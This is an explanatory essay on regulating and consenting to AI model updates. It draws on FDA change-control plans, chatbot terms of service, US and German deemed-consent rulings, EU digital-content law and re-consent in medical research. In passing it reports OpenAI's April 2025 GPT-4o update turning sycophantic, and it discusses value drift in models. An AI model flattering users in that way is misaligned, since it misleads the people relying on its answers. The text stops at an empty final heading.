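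Patients have had some influence on the general policy. In October 2020 the FDA consulted its Patient Engagement Advisory Committee about AI devices, and a year later it held a workshop for patients, carers and clinicians on what information people need about these devices. Neither event gave patients a say in which changes would be pre-approved for any particular device.

Once the FDA has authorised the margin, the manufacturer can't quietly change it, because changing a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) generally requires a new submission. A new version that reduced alarms but missed too many emergencies would fail the test. A PCCP can therefore prevent some value drift, as long as the plan defines the value in measurable terms.

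### Why general-purpose models are a poor fit

PCCPs suit devices with a well-defined purpose. Another of the FDA's examples is software that detects misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays. If the manufacturer retrains it to detect collapsed lungs as well, the manufacturer must file a new submission, even if the new function is just as accurate. A general-purpose model, by contrast, can write a poem and comment on chest pain in the same conversation, and a new version may improve or damage abilities that nobody had listed.

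The provider would also have to describe its updates well in advance. A description such as "better response style" is too vague to test, and a company that changes its chatbot every few weeks may not know what it will want to change next year. If the company wrote the plan broadly enough to cover everything, the FDA would have little reason to believe the tests were adequate.

Fixed criteria are good at stopping a company from ignoring a problem it already knows how to measure, but much weaker against a new one, as GPT-4o illustrates. A plan written in early 2025 would probably have relied on OpenAI's existing launch tests. None of those tracked sycophancy, so the plan might have let the April update through too. If the criteria had included sycophancy, a poor score would have blocked the launch regardless of the A/B test results.

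Parts of the method would still be useful outside medicine. A chatbot provider could keep test data away from its developers, compare each version with one from a year earlier, and commit to thresholds before seeing the results. None of this requires a fixed intended use for the whole model. A provider could start with a few uses where mistakes are especially serious, such as conversations about suicide.

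When a medical device is built on another company's general-purpose model, the device's manufacturer holds the FDA authorisation, but the other company can change the model. If the device called the model through an alias, its behaviour could change without any action by the manufacturer. Using a snapshot would prevent most such changes until the provider retired it. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice of retirement, which could leave very little time to test a replacement and make a new submission. A PCCP might cover some replacements, but *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, a 2026 review, warns that a plan does not permit "unrestricted model replacement".

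### The FDA's position on generative AI

The FDA has not yet decided how to regulate devices that use generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content). Its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a group of outside advisers, discussed these devices at its first meeting in 2024 and digital mental health devices in 2025, as MedTech Dive reported. On 18 August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper for comment, and said in its announcement that generative AI devices may carry "unique risks" compared with other AI devices (FDA, 2026). Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The discussion paper contains 26 questions, some of them about AI agents.

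One proposal is to set requirements according to how much a device matters clinically and how independently it acts. Another is a "competency assessment", which the FDA modelled loosely on the way doctors train and qualify. According to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI*, a device would first be tested on benchmarks and then have its performance confirmed in clinical use. This could suit a model with many abilities better than a single accuracy score. But the comparison with doctors is limited, because a provider can replace a model overnight after it passes. The assessment would have to apply to a particular version, and the FDA would still need a rule for deciding when to reassess a new one.

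The paper partly addresses this problem by suggesting that manufacturers may need to monitor the underlying general-purpose model as well as their own product. It also raises the idea of a master file, through which a model's provider could give the FDA technical information to support reviews of devices built on that model. Submitting a file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each manufacturer would still have to prove that its own device was safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). The manufacturer would therefore remain responsible for a model it does not control, even if the provider helped with the evidence.

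In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way, even as consumer tools multiplied. The legal definition of a medical device depends on intended use, so a general chatbot does not become one simply because people ask it about their symptoms. Many people who get health advice from AI therefore rely on models that providers can update without following any PCCP.

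The FDA accepted comments until 19 October and received more than 500, with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reported that American and British regulators speaking at an industry conference in Boston that month were still working on their frameworks for generative AI.

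## Changes to terms of service and to digital products

When someone asks a chatbot about chest pain, usually no regulator is checking the chatbot's updates, but the user does have a contract with its provider. OpenAI could add a clause to that contract barring group lawsuits without changing how ChatGPT answers. It could also retrain the model to be curt and leave the contract as it is, because the contract doesn't specify how the answers should sound.

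Most model updates change the product but not the contract, so even a strict law requiring agreement to new terms will rarely apply to them.

### What the providers' terms allow

When a customer signs up, the company reserves the right to change the product later. The American version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) lets the company modify its services "at any time without notice to you". Anthropic will try to give reasonable notice if it stops offering a service, but that does not obviously cover putting a new model in the same chatbot.

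OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) promises Americans 30 days' notice of changes "to these Terms" that materially harm them. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* makes the same promise without the words "to these Terms", so a European customer can argue that the promise also covers harmful changes to ChatGPT itself.

Under general terms that also cover its Gemini chatbot, Google (2026) promises Americans reasonable notice of material changes that harm their use of a service. In the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), Google (2026) also promises to change services only for valid reasons. The European version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) is also more generous to users than the American one.

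| Provider and region | Changing the service | Changing the terms | If the customer objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, US | No general promise of notice | 30 days' notice of materially harmful changes | Must stop using it |
| OpenAI, Europe | 30 days' notice of materially harmful changes | Same | Must stop using it |
| Anthropic, US | No notice required | Continued use counts as agreement | Must stop using it |
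| Anthropic, EEA | 30 days' notice, where feasible, of a material cut in features, availability or functionality | Usually 30 days' notice if the change is likely to affect users | Can cancel, with a partial refund for subscriptions bought on its website |
| Google, US | Reasonable notice of materially harmful changes, except in urgent cases | Reasonable notice of material changes, with exceptions | Can leave and export content |
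| Google, EEA | Valid reason, and email notice of harmful changes except in urgent cases | Reasonable notice of material changes, with exceptions | Can end the contract if a service change does more than minor harm |

Where notice depends on how harmful a change is, the company makes the first judgement. None of the three commits to preserving a model's tone, opinions or readiness to refuse. A severe regression might count as a loss of functionality, but value drift could easily fall outside all of their commitments.

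American subscribers have firmer rights over price changes than over model changes. OpenAI and Anthropic promise them at least 30 days' notice before raising a subscription's price, but neither promises similar notice before making the model worse at the same price. OpenAI's arbitration clause sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Americans can reject an update to this clause and keep using ChatGPT under the previous one, but they have no similar right to keep the previous model.

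One reason for the difference may be that new wording is much easier to explain than new behaviour. Google (2026) summarised its July changes for European users section by section, even noting the removal of a link to a defunct website. Nobody can compare two versions of a model line by line like this.

### When new terms bind an American customer

A contract normally needs an offer and an acceptance, but companies with millions of customers rarely wait for each one to accept new terms. They announce the terms and treat silence or continued use as acceptance, which is called deemed consent.

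People sometimes agree through conduct, as when a shopper puts a basket on the checkout counter and agrees to pay without saying so. But a customer who keeps using a phone line may just need to make calls, and may never have seen the offer the company thinks they accepted.

Joe Douglas's long-distance telephone provider sold its business to Talk America, which posted a revised contract on its website with extra charges, an arbitration clause and a ban on class actions. Douglas, who says he paid automatically by credit card and had no reason to visit the site, used the service for four more years. In *Douglas v. US District Court* (2007), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, ruled that the new terms did not bind him. The court reasoned that a revised contract is "merely an offer" and that customers have no duty to keep checking for one,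 since Douglas would have had to compare every word of the contract every day.

The court left open whether continued use would count as acceptance after proper notice. In a case against the credit agency Experian, the same court held that a clause in the original contract allowing later changes does not remove the need for notice, as the law firm Carlton Fields describes in *Ninth Circuit Holds That a Change of Terms Provision Cannot Bind Parties*. A lower court had thought that a customer accepted four years of changes simply by logging on to the website.

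According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Time to Rethink Amending Online Agreements* (2022), some court decisions that year suggested that companies needed a record of each user actively agreeing to amended terms, although most online services emailed users and treated continued use as agreement. In a later case, Amazon did not produce the email it had sent to its drivers. In *Amazon Screws Up Its TOS Amendments (Again)*, the law professor Eric Goldman complained that the court had therefore again avoided deciding whether each amendment needs fresh agreement.

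In *Godun v. JustAnswer LLC* (2025), the Ninth Circuit applied the general test for online contracts, which requires reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms and an action, such as clicking a button, that unambiguously shows agreement. JustAnswer had not met that test, so merely signing up or continuing to use its site did not bind the customers who sued.

Two decisions from 2026 show how unpredictable the results can be. Two women sued Tile, which makes tags for finding lost belongings, because stalkers had allegedly used its tags to follow them. Tile had emailed account holders in October 2023 to say that using its app from 26 November would mean agreeing to new terms, including a stricter arbitration clause. One of the women found the email in her spam folder months later. The other never knew about the email, and opened the app in March 2024 to look for her alleged stalker's tag.

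In *Ireland-Gordy v. Tile, Inc.* (2026), the Ninth Circuit held that both women had agreed to the new terms. Tile had promised in its earlier terms not to enforce material changes to the arbitration section unless users "expressly agree". The court decided that using the app was express agreement, because Tile had told users in the email that it would be.

Goldman, in *Ninth Circuit Allows TOS Amendment by Email*, objects that the court never considered emails that fail to arrive or sit unseen in spam folders. He is right that the reasoning stretches the idea of agreement a long way. The woman searching for her stalker's tag was trying to protect herself, and it is hard to see how her search showed that she agreed to arbitration. The judges themselves thought Tile could have shown users a pop-up when they next opened the app.

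Five months later, the same court refused to hold an employee of the laboratory equipment maker Thermo Fisher to an arbitration agreement that the company had emailed to staff in 2019. The company relied on unopened emails and an expired opt-out period, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Thermo Fisher may have hit “send”*, but the court held that California law requires both notice and mutual assent. Tile, unlike Thermo Fisher, could at least point to something its users had done. Neither decision is binding precedent, but Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026), in *When Arbitration Emails Go Unread*, expect lawyers to cite the Thermo Fisher ruling against other companies that depend on emailed notices.

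The photo-storage site Photobucket tried to use deemed consent to license old pictures for AI. In 2024 it emailed users, most of whom had stopped using the site years earlier. According to Goldman's *Photobucket’s Attempted TOS Amendment Mostly Fails*, it claimed rights over biometric information from the photos of anyone who did not opt out within 45 days, and even users who clicked the link to delete their accounts were asked to accept new terms. Olshan's *Colorado Federal Court Allows Privacy and AI Training Claims to Proceed* reports that the users who sued allege their only choices were AI training or deletion of their photos. The court let the claims continue.

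These cases all concern new contractual rights, mostly over where customers may sue. A provider that has already reserved the right to modify its model needs no new right, so it can retrain the model without emailing customers a notice that a court might find inadequate. California law implies a duty of good faith in every contract, and a customer could accuse a provider of abusing its freedom to make changes. But that duty is vague, so customers can't rely on it to prevent a change in the model's tone.

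### The FTC's warning about quiet changes

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, can act against unfair or deceptive conduct even if no customer sues. In a blog post on 13 February 2024, its staff warned AI companies that they might break the law if they promised to protect users' data, then began using it for AI training and disclosed this only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to their terms or privacy policy.

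The staff cited the FTC's 2004 case against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme. Gateway had promised not to sell or rent customers' personal information without their explicit consent. In 2003 it began renting out the information, including children's ages, and then rewrote its privacy policy to allow this. The FTC alleged that applying the new policy to information collected under the old promise was unfair. In the settlement, Gateway gave up the $4,608 it had earned and agreed not to share the older information unless customers opted in.

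The 2024 post is no longer a reliable guide to the FTC's attitude to AI. Staff wrote it when Lina Khan chaired the agency, and such posts were never legally binding. Wired reported in October 2025 that the FTC, under new leadership, had removed several AI posts from Khan's time. That December, the FTC set aside an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing service, citing the Trump administration's AI policy. The principle in the Gateway case seems more likely to last, because it concerns broken promises rather than AI, and the FTC brought the case under a Republican chairman.

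The principle protects data that people have already handed over. It would apply to a model update only if the provider had promised something about the model, so a company that had promised nothing would face much less legal risk. A company that sold customers access to a snapshot that "never changes" and then replaced the weights without telling them might well be deceiving them.

### Anthropic asks about training, August 2025

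On 28 August 2025 Anthropic announced that it wanted to train its models on the chats of people with Free, Pro and Max accounts, which it had generally not done before. Pinkston (2025), in *Anthropic Announces Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, describes the change as giving users a choice about their data. This choice did not extend to the company's commercial services.

Existing users saw a pop-up with a large "Accept" button and, in smaller type, a switch that allowed training on their chats and was on by default. They could put off the decision until 28 September, a deadline that Anthropic later moved to 8 October. After that, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. Anthropic would keep chats for up to five years if the user allowed training and for 30 days if not. The new rule applied only to new chats and old ones that the user resumed.

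This is much closer to renewed consent than Tile's email, because Anthropic interrupted people, asked about one specific change, and let them refuse without losing the service. Even when people refuse, though, Anthropic's terms allow it to train on chats that it flags for safety review or that users rate with a thumbs up or down.

Having training switched on by default weakens the agreement considerably, because someone who clicked "Accept" to get back to work agreed to it, perhaps without noticing the switch. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice held that a pre-ticked box is not consent under data-protection law, although a company can sometimes process data on another legal ground. Anthropic would have learned far more about what people wanted if it had left the switch unset and required them to choose.

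Anthropic let these users refuse to have their chats used to train future Claude models, but it did not ask whether they wanted those models or give them a say in how the models would respond to them. Still, the episode makes it harder for a provider to argue that it is impossible to ask a very large number of users a question.

### Germany's ruling against silent agreement

German banks used to change their terms by writing to customers at least two months ahead and treating anyone who didn't object in time as having agreed. The federation of German consumer organisations sued Postbank over clauses that allowed this. On 27 April 2021 the Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof), Germany's highest civil court, declared them invalid for consumers.

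The court objected mainly to the breadth of the deemed-consent clauses. Postbank could have treated customers' silence as consent to any change, even to the basic bargain between what the customer paid and what the bank provided. For changes that fundamental, the court required an amending contract, in which the bank makes an offer and the customer actually accepts it. The ruling does not clearly forbid every form of deemed consent, so a clause limited to minor, specified adjustments might survive.

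The banks could not rely on continued use as consent either. In November 2024 the same court ordered a savings bank to repay €192 in fees to a customer who had kept using his account, and paid the fees, for years after the bank introduced them, reasoning that using the account showed only that he wanted to make payments. An American court following the Tile decision could easily have treated the same behaviour as agreement.

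The 2021 ruling applied the general German law on standard terms, so its reasoning extends beyond banking. Postbank gave its customers twice as much notice as OpenAI promises Europeans, and it treated their silence as consent. If OpenAI relied on continued use to impose new terms that changed the basic bargain, a German consumer would have a good argument that those terms did not apply. That argument requires a changed term, so Europeans have to look to a different law when only the product itself changes.

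### A chatbot that turns blunt, under EU law

Article 19 of the EU's Directive 2019/770 on digital content and services covers products that change during a contract. Germany implemented it in section 327r of its Civil Code. The directive protects consumers who pay and many who provide personal data instead of paying.

Lena, a hypothetical customer in Vienna, pays €20 a month for a general-purpose chatbot. She uses it to draft emails and, in the evenings, to talk about her day. In March the provider retrains the model to be brief and blunt.

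Article 19 applies to changes beyond those needed to keep the product in "conformity", meaning up to the standard that the contract and the law require. A security patch would fall outside it. So might a rollback that repairs a serious fault, such as OpenAI's withdrawal of the sycophantic GPT-4o update. But a provider that made an already conforming model blunter would have to meet several conditions.

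The contract must allow the change and give a valid reason for it. The reasons in OpenAI's European terms include new technologies and changes in the "usual course of developing our Services". Almost any update would fit that description. A court could accept it, since customers know that chatbots change, or could find it too broad to count as a valid reason. The FDA would be unlikely to accept a change plan written in such general language.

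The change must also come at no additional cost to Lena. This is easy to satisfy if her subscription stays at €20.

The provider must inform Lena of the change clearly and comprehensibly. If the change does more than minor harm to her access or use, the provider must also notify her reasonably in advance, in a form she can keep, such as an email. The notice must describe the change and its timing and explain her right to leave. Updating without notice breaks this condition. Promising her a "better response style" would probably break it too, because she could not tell from those words that the chatbot was about to stop comforting her.

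The harm must also be more than minor for Lena to end the contract. The directive's preamble calls for an objective assessment based on the product's nature and purpose and on what is normal for products of its type, so her disappointment is not enough. The provider would point out that the model still drafts her emails well. She could reply that conversation is one of a chatbot's main purposes, and her case would be stronger if the provider had advertised the model's warmth, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.1. Users of a companion app like Replika would have an even stronger case, because they are paying for an affectionate companion.

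If Lena succeeds, she can leave free of charge within 30 days of receiving the information or of the change, whichever is later. She would also get back money paid in advance, which would be €180 if she left a €240 annual plan after three months.

The consumer loses this right if the provider lets her keep the product without the change, at no extra cost, and the product remains in conformity. OpenAI did something similar when it restored GPT-4o for its subscribers in August 2025. Offering a "Friendly" style is less likely to qualify, because it makes the new model imitate the old one. Charging more for the old model would not qualify.

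No court appears to have ruled on whether a chatbot's change of tone can do more than minor harm. Article 19 also doesn't specify what happens if a provider ignores its conditions. One plausible answer is that the old version remains the standard, so the blunt model counts as defective and Lena can demand a repair. But it is uncertain whether a court would order a provider to restore a model's earlier personality.

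Article 19 suits a loss of capability better than a shift in the model's values. If the new model could no longer write German, Lena could show a judge the failed emails. If it had become slightly more favourable to landlords, she would struggle to prove the change, let alone that it harmed her "use". A prospective tenant whom a landlord assesses with the same chatbot has no claim under Article 19, because the tenant is not the consumer in that contract. A company that builds on the model through the API has no claim either, because it is not a consumer.

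### Do people read terms and notices?

Hardly anyone reads the terms when signing up. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the sites of 90 software companies. They reported in 2014 that only one or two in every thousand retail shoppers opened the licence agreement, and that most of those left before they could have read much of it. The result is more credible because the visitors were shopping for real products and did not know that researchers would study their reading habits.

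Communication researchers Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 American students to sign up for NameDrop, a fictitious social network. The students could skip the privacy policy with a "quick join" button, and 74% did. The terms of service would have taken 15 to 17 minutes to read at a normal speed, but students spent an average of 51 seconds on them. The researchers had hidden clauses in the terms that let NameDrop pass data to employers and the National Security Agency and required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. About 93% agreed to the terms, and 98% did not mention the clause about children when the researchers asked about their concerns.

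Clicking "I agree" appears to be weak evidence that a person knows what has changed, and continued use is weaker still, although students joining a free network may be more careless than people with something at stake.

Short, well-timed notices work better. In a 2007 experiment led by Nathaniel Good, 222 people decided whether to install programs, some of which came with intrusive extras. A brief summary shown before installation significantly reduced the number of installations, and one shown afterwards led a significant number of people to uninstall. Many still installed programs they later regretted. A provider could show such a summary in the chat window, where people would see it while using the updated model, but it would have to describe the update's drawbacks as well as its improvements.

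### The case for deemed consent

A service with hundreds of millions of users cannot wait for all of them to answer, because some accounts are dormant and some email addresses no longer work. If every change required consent, the provider would have to maintain the old contract, and perhaps the old model, for everyone who never replied. It might also have to leave a dangerous fault in place while it waited. After 2021, German banks spent months chasing customers for agreement, and some threatened to close the accounts of those who had not answered.

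This argument strongly supports letting companies make some changes without consent, but it gives little support for treating silence as consent. Once a company records silence as agreement, it can say that the customer accepted the change, and the customer has to explain why they didn't object to something they may never have seen. The approach in Article 19 is more honest because it openly allows the provider to change the product without consent, provided that the provider has a valid reason, explains the change properly and lets the customer end the contract if the harm is more than minor.

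Asking people who still use the service for renewed consent is also easier than it sounds. A provider can ask them the next time they log in, as Anthropic did when it asked about training, and leave dormant accounts until their owners return. It can make urgent safety fixes at once and explain them afterwards.

Asking for consent to every change would not work, because people who see a pop-up each week will soon click through it as quickly as the students in Obar's study clicked through NameDrop's terms. To get a meaningful answer, a provider has to ask rarely, about one change at a time, and without preselecting an answer.

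## Asking again in medical research

Medical researchers have long asked participants to renew their consent. A trial can run for years, and meanwhile doctors may discover a new side effect or a better drug may become available. A patient who joined at the start agreed to something that has since changed, much like a person who has used the same chatbot through several updates.

### What the American rules require

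The main US rules are in title 45, part 46 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017) gives the current text. They cover research that a federal agency conducts, funds or regulates. They would not normally cover a company that tests a new chatbot on its own users with its own money.

An institutional review board, or ethics board, must approve most such studies. It has at least five members, including one whose main concerns lie outside science and one with no other connection to the institution. Members may not review a project in which they have a conflict of interest.

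Section 46.108 requires researchers to get the board's approval before they change a study, unless the change is needed to remove an apparent immediate hazard to participants. The chair or an experienced member can approve a minor change alone, but only the full board can reject one. Under section 46.116, researchers also promise, where appropriate, to tell participants about significant new findings that may affect their willingness to continue. Participants can leave at any time without penalty.

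"Willingness to continue" is an unusual trigger because it depends on whether participants might change their minds. The German works council's right depends on whether software can monitor staff, and FDA review depends on effects on safety or effectiveness. If AI providers had to follow the medical research rule, making a chatbot colder or more flattering could count as a significant change even if its test scores stayed the same.

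The US rules never mention "re-consent". *New Information Provided to Previously Enrolled Research Subjects* (2020), by SACHRP, the committee that advises the US health secretary on research ethics, explains that researchers must share the new information, but that the rules don't say how significant it must be or how to share it. International guidelines from the medical research body CIOMS are stricter and tell researchers to renew each participant's consent after any substantive change.

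### A conversation, a letter or a new signature

Ethics boards have to choose how researchers will tell participants about new information. *Communicating New Information to Currently Enrolled Research Subjects* (2026), a tip sheet from the US National Institutes of Health, advises boards to consider whether a reasonable person would find the information important, how urgent it is and what stage the participant has reached. A new risk, a smaller expected benefit, extra visits or a new lead researcher may affect someone's willingness to continue, but an increase in the number of participants usually won't.

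The tip sheet includes SACHRP's suggestions for people already in a study. This is the version for changes that are not time-sensitive:

| Stage of the study | Minor change | Significant change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still recruiting | Conversation | Signed addendum | Full new consent form |
| Recruitment over, treatment continuing | Conversation | Signed addendum | Signed addendum |
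| Treatment finished | Conversation | Conversation | Conversation |

Staff record each conversation in the study's files. If the matter is urgent, they talk to participants first and collect any signature later.

A letter is another option. In *Do all subjects need to be reconsented with the revised consent form*, WCG, a company that runs ethics boards, recommends one for some information that is simple but important. A conversation is enough to tell someone that they no longer need an eye exam at their next visit.

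Northwestern University's *Reconsent or Notification of Study Participant* (2020) warns that having participants sign the whole revised form again may be easier for the researcher but teach them less, and it advises staff to highlight what is new. The Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP) likewise wants review boards to use the least burdensome method and not make people initial every page after each small change.

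SACHRP even accepts that a participant who keeps coming to appointments after hearing the new information may sometimes be showing continued consent. This is deemed consent, but much better than Tile's email, because the researchers know the participant has received the information.

Many changes to a study never lead researchers to ask participants for consent again. *Optimizing Palliative Cancer Surgery Trial Completion* reports that the organisers of S1316, a trial of surgery for bowel obstruction in cancer patients, amended it frequently, yet no patient had to consent again. Researchers can at least publish such decisions. *Stress Biology, Vaginal Microbiome Dynamics, and Diagnostic Outcomes*, the protocol of a study of women with abnormal cervical screening results, lists the major changes in each version and whether they required new consent. AI providers could easily include the same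 information in their release notes.

### Urgent changes

Some changes to a study are too urgent to wait for the board's approval or for every participant to sign a new consent form. OHRP's *IRB Review of Protocol and Informed Consent Changes in Cooperative Group Protocols* (2008), a memo from the federal office that oversees the rules, explains that researchers can warn current participants of a new risk without the board's approval. They can also start extra safety checks at once if these are necessary to remove an immediate hazard. But if the new risk means the consent form no longer meets the legal requirements, they cannot enrol anyone else until the board has approved a corrected one.

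Researchers who use the immediate-hazard exception have to justify it afterwards. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Changes to eliminate an apparent immediate hazard to subjects* describes such changes as rare and requires a report within five business days for experimental devices and 14 for other studies. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Organization Policy on Review of Changes in Approved Research* (2025) has the board then decide whether the changed study is consistent with participants' continued welfare.

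The need for urgent fixes is a good argument against requiring consent for every update, but an exception for such fixes addresses most of it. The exception would probably have covered OpenAI's late-night edit to GPT-4o's system prompt in April 2025, though not the retirement of a model to save money. However, a company could be tempted to describe any unpopular change as a safety fix, and AI providers don't have to justify their decisions to an ethics board two weeks later.

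### What happens when researchers ask

The best-known test of renewed consent comes from Adult Changes in Thought (ACT), a long-running American study of ageing and dementia. Its researchers wanted to put participants' genetic data in a national database, which the original consent had not covered. *Glad You Asked* (Ludman and colleagues, 2010) describes the results, and *Respecting Autonomy Over Time* (Wallace, Gourna and colleagues, 2015) gives the full breakdown. Of 1,340 people contacted, 1,159 agreed, 152 declined and 29 were ineligible. The breakdown covers only people the researchers had contacted, so it does not show how many could not be reached.

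Ludman's team also surveyed some of those who had agreed. *Re-contacting participants for inclusion in the database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP)* (Cote, Harrison and colleagues, 2014) reports that 69% said it was very important that the researchers had asked. An opt-out system would have been unacceptable to 40%. Trinidad et al. (2011) report that 67% would have rejected notice after the fact, hardly fewer than the 70% who would have rejected sharing with neither notice nor permission. The survey left out those who had refused, and people who have just been asked politely may be inclined to approve of asking.

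The ACT researchers were still in regular contact with their participants. Cote and colleagues made the same request to people from three lung cancer studies in Detroit, some of whom had heard nothing for ten years. They sent letters and then telephoned.

Two other cases show how many people don't answer when asked for consent. *From opt-out to opt-in consent for secondary use of medical data* describes a Dutch hospital that began asking patients to opt in to research with their records and leftover samples. *An Update From the Pediatric Proton Consortium Registry* (2018) reports on children treated with proton therapy. When they turned 18, one hospital asked them for their own consent.

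| Group | People | Agreed | Refused | Not found or no final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 1,340 | 86% | 11% | None listed |
| Detroit lung cancer studies | 1,833 | 42% | 5% | 51% |
| Dutch hospital | 101,437 | 65% | 8% | 27% |
| Proton registry | 28 | 21% | 7% | 71% |

Among the people in Detroit who gave a definite answer, 11% refused, about the same as in ACT. Detroit's low rate of consent therefore came mostly from losing touch with participants. The researchers could not find 37% of participants, and another 14% said they would return the form but never did, which may have been a polite way to refuse. Cote and colleagues reached 72% of white participants and 56% of Black participants, and 68% of women and 48% of men. Among the people they reached, none of these groups was significantly more likely to refuse.

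Asking again can work even after many years. *Australia*, a review of that country's rules on sharing genomic data, cites a 2002 study whose researchers recontacted 1,409 of 1,494 blood donors after 11 years. Of those recontacted, 93% agreed to further research.

With so many people not answering, the result can depend on how researchers treat silence. The proton registry used to remove patients who had not replied after three attempts. Its ethics board later changed the policy to keep them unless they objected. Of the 28 young adults in the table, the old policy kept 6 and the new one would have kept 26.

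Many organisations that think they should ask for consent again don't do so. *Re-consent practices in biobanks in Japan* (Terui-Kohbata, Ueda and Yoshida, 2025) surveyed 21 biobanks, which store samples for research. About 71% thought renewed consent was necessary, but only 3 of the 12 that held children's samples had ever obtained it.

### Broad and dynamic consent

Broad consent means agreeing once to a range of future uses. US rules allow it for storing and reusing identifiable data and samples. The consent form must describe the types of research clearly enough that a reasonable person would expect their consent to cover the studies that follow. Unless participants will be told about each study, the form must also warn them that they might have refused some of the studies. If someone refuses broad consent, a review board cannot later waive their consent for the same purpose.

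Broad consent saves money and keeps old samples useful. In *Data in question*, a survey of European biobank staff, 60% said their consent forms covered many projects without asking participants again. Cote and colleagues spent about $48 on each person they tried to reach, money that a broader original form could have saved.

But people's tolerance depends partly on who will use the material. In *Evaluating the Consent Preferences of UK Research Volunteers*, 58% of volunteers were happy for the same researcher to use their DNA again to study the same disease without contacting them. The share fell to 44% for a different disease and to 31% for a different researcher studying the same one. A hospital that replaces one company's AI model with another's could meet a similar reaction, even if the new model does the same job.

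Dynamic consent lets people make more detailed choices online and change them later. *Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study* (Mascalzoni, Melotti and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works in a study of 13,393 adults in northern Italy. Participants must accept some conditions, such as blood tests, to join. They can log in at any time to change other choices, including whether researchers may share their data with partners, contact them again or keep using their samples after they die.

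The system keeps researchers and participants in touch, which could prevent the losses seen in Detroit. When the pandemic began, the team quickly contacted more than 4,000 people about a COVID-19 study. When it wanted to change its policy on telling people their genetic results, it first studied what participants wanted, then gave them more options.

Few people use such choices, however. In *Individuals' preferences for future biological sample and genomic data sharing*, Haas, Madelli and colleagues (2026) studied 18,212 Australians who took part in genetic screening. Only 23.5% answered any of the optional questions about future research, and the rest gave broad consent. Of those who answered, 78% would share data with universities but only 34% with companies, and 57.5% wanted to hear about every use.

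The low response was partly due to how the questions were presented. Most participants had to open a separate page to find them, and most of those who made no choices never opened it. Another 86 people, most of them because of a technical problem, got a version that led everyone through the page, and 87% of them answered. That group is small and not a random sample, but the difference is large. Most AI users would probably never see a choice offered through a settings page.

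Only 282 of the Australians ever changed an answer. Many did so within an hour of first choosing, but changes also clustered after people received their test results and after an email announcing that the portal was closing. People seem to reconsider when something happens, so asking them again at the right time may be more useful than a standing option to change their answers.

### The case for asking again

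One argument for renewed consent is that an agreement covers only what a person knew about when they made it. ACT's participants had agreed to join a study of ageing, but not to have their data put in a national database. Similarly, someone who chose a frank chatbot has not agreed to an update that makes it flattering.

Defenders of broad consent can reply that people may knowingly accept a range of changes in advance. In the research that Wallace and colleagues reviewed, some participants were puzzled by a new request for consent because they thought they had already agreed. This reply works well for stored samples, since new research on an old blood sample doesn't change the donor's treatment. The US rules don't extend broad consent to treatment, so people can't use it to agree in advance to any drug a researcher might try. A chatbot update is more like a change of treatment, because it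 alters what the user receives.

People also arrange their lives around the version they have. Trial participants plan work and childcare around appointments, and a novelist may build a method around GPT-4o. This reliance arguably justifies giving people time to adapt but not a veto, which would make a product harder to change the longer people used it. But time helps little if there is no equivalent to move to, and a company that encouraged people to become attached to its product should have to do more for them.

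Finally, having to ask limits the power of whoever wants the change, because they must explain it beforehand and may be refused. Trinidad's team found that ACT's participants saw the request as evidence of the researchers' respect.

Whoever writes a consent request can influence the answer, as Anthropic did by switching training on by default. In medical research, the ethics board approves the consent form and can send someone to watch the consent process. The US rules also forbid forms that make participants give up legal rights, whereas Tile used its email to tighten an arbitration clause. Without such outside checks, a consent request may protect the company, which gains a record of agreement, more than the person who clicked.

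### The case against

People who receive too many requests stop reading them, as they do with terms of service. Participants disagree about whether even one new request is worthwhile. In a survey of cancer patients cited by Wallace and colleagues, 58% called renewed consent a waste of time and money, yet 52% said it would make them feel respected and involved, so some patients must have held both opinions.

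Ethics boards limit this fatigue by asking for a new signature only when a change seems important enough. But they then have to guess what participants care about, and Wallace and colleagues complain that participants are missing from that discussion. The Italian study's approach of consulting participants before changing a policy is a sensible remedy.

Another objection is that one refusal could block a benefit for everyone else. If a provider needed unanimous consent from 10,000 users, and each had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of refusing, the probability that nobody refused would be

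0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.000045,

or about 1 in 22,000. Almost no update would ever go ahead.

Medical research avoids this because a refusal usually binds only the person who makes it. The 152 people who declined in ACT kept their own data out of the database, and the other 1,159 still contributed theirs. Refusals can still distort the results, since those who refuse may differ from those who agree. An AI provider can similarly let individuals refuse to have their chats used for training. But it can honour their refusal of a new model only by running the old one as well. If people want the power to stop an update for everyone, it is better given to a representative body such as a works council, which can weigh one group's objections against another's gains.

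The hardest objection to answer is that a request for renewed consent may not reach the people most affected. Genetic research has the same problem, because a participant's DNA can reveal information about relatives who never joined the study. A prospective tenant whose landlord consults a chatbot is in a similar position.

If these people are hard to reach, someone else should protect their interests. Under the eCFR text, a board generally cannot waive consent just because asking is impractical. It must also find that the research involves no more than minimal risk and that the waiver won't harm participants' rights or welfare. By that standard, a provider could slightly change a model's writing style without asking for consent, but would need consent for an update that makes the model judge job applicants more harshly, even if the applicants are hard to find.

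### Where the comparison with AI fails

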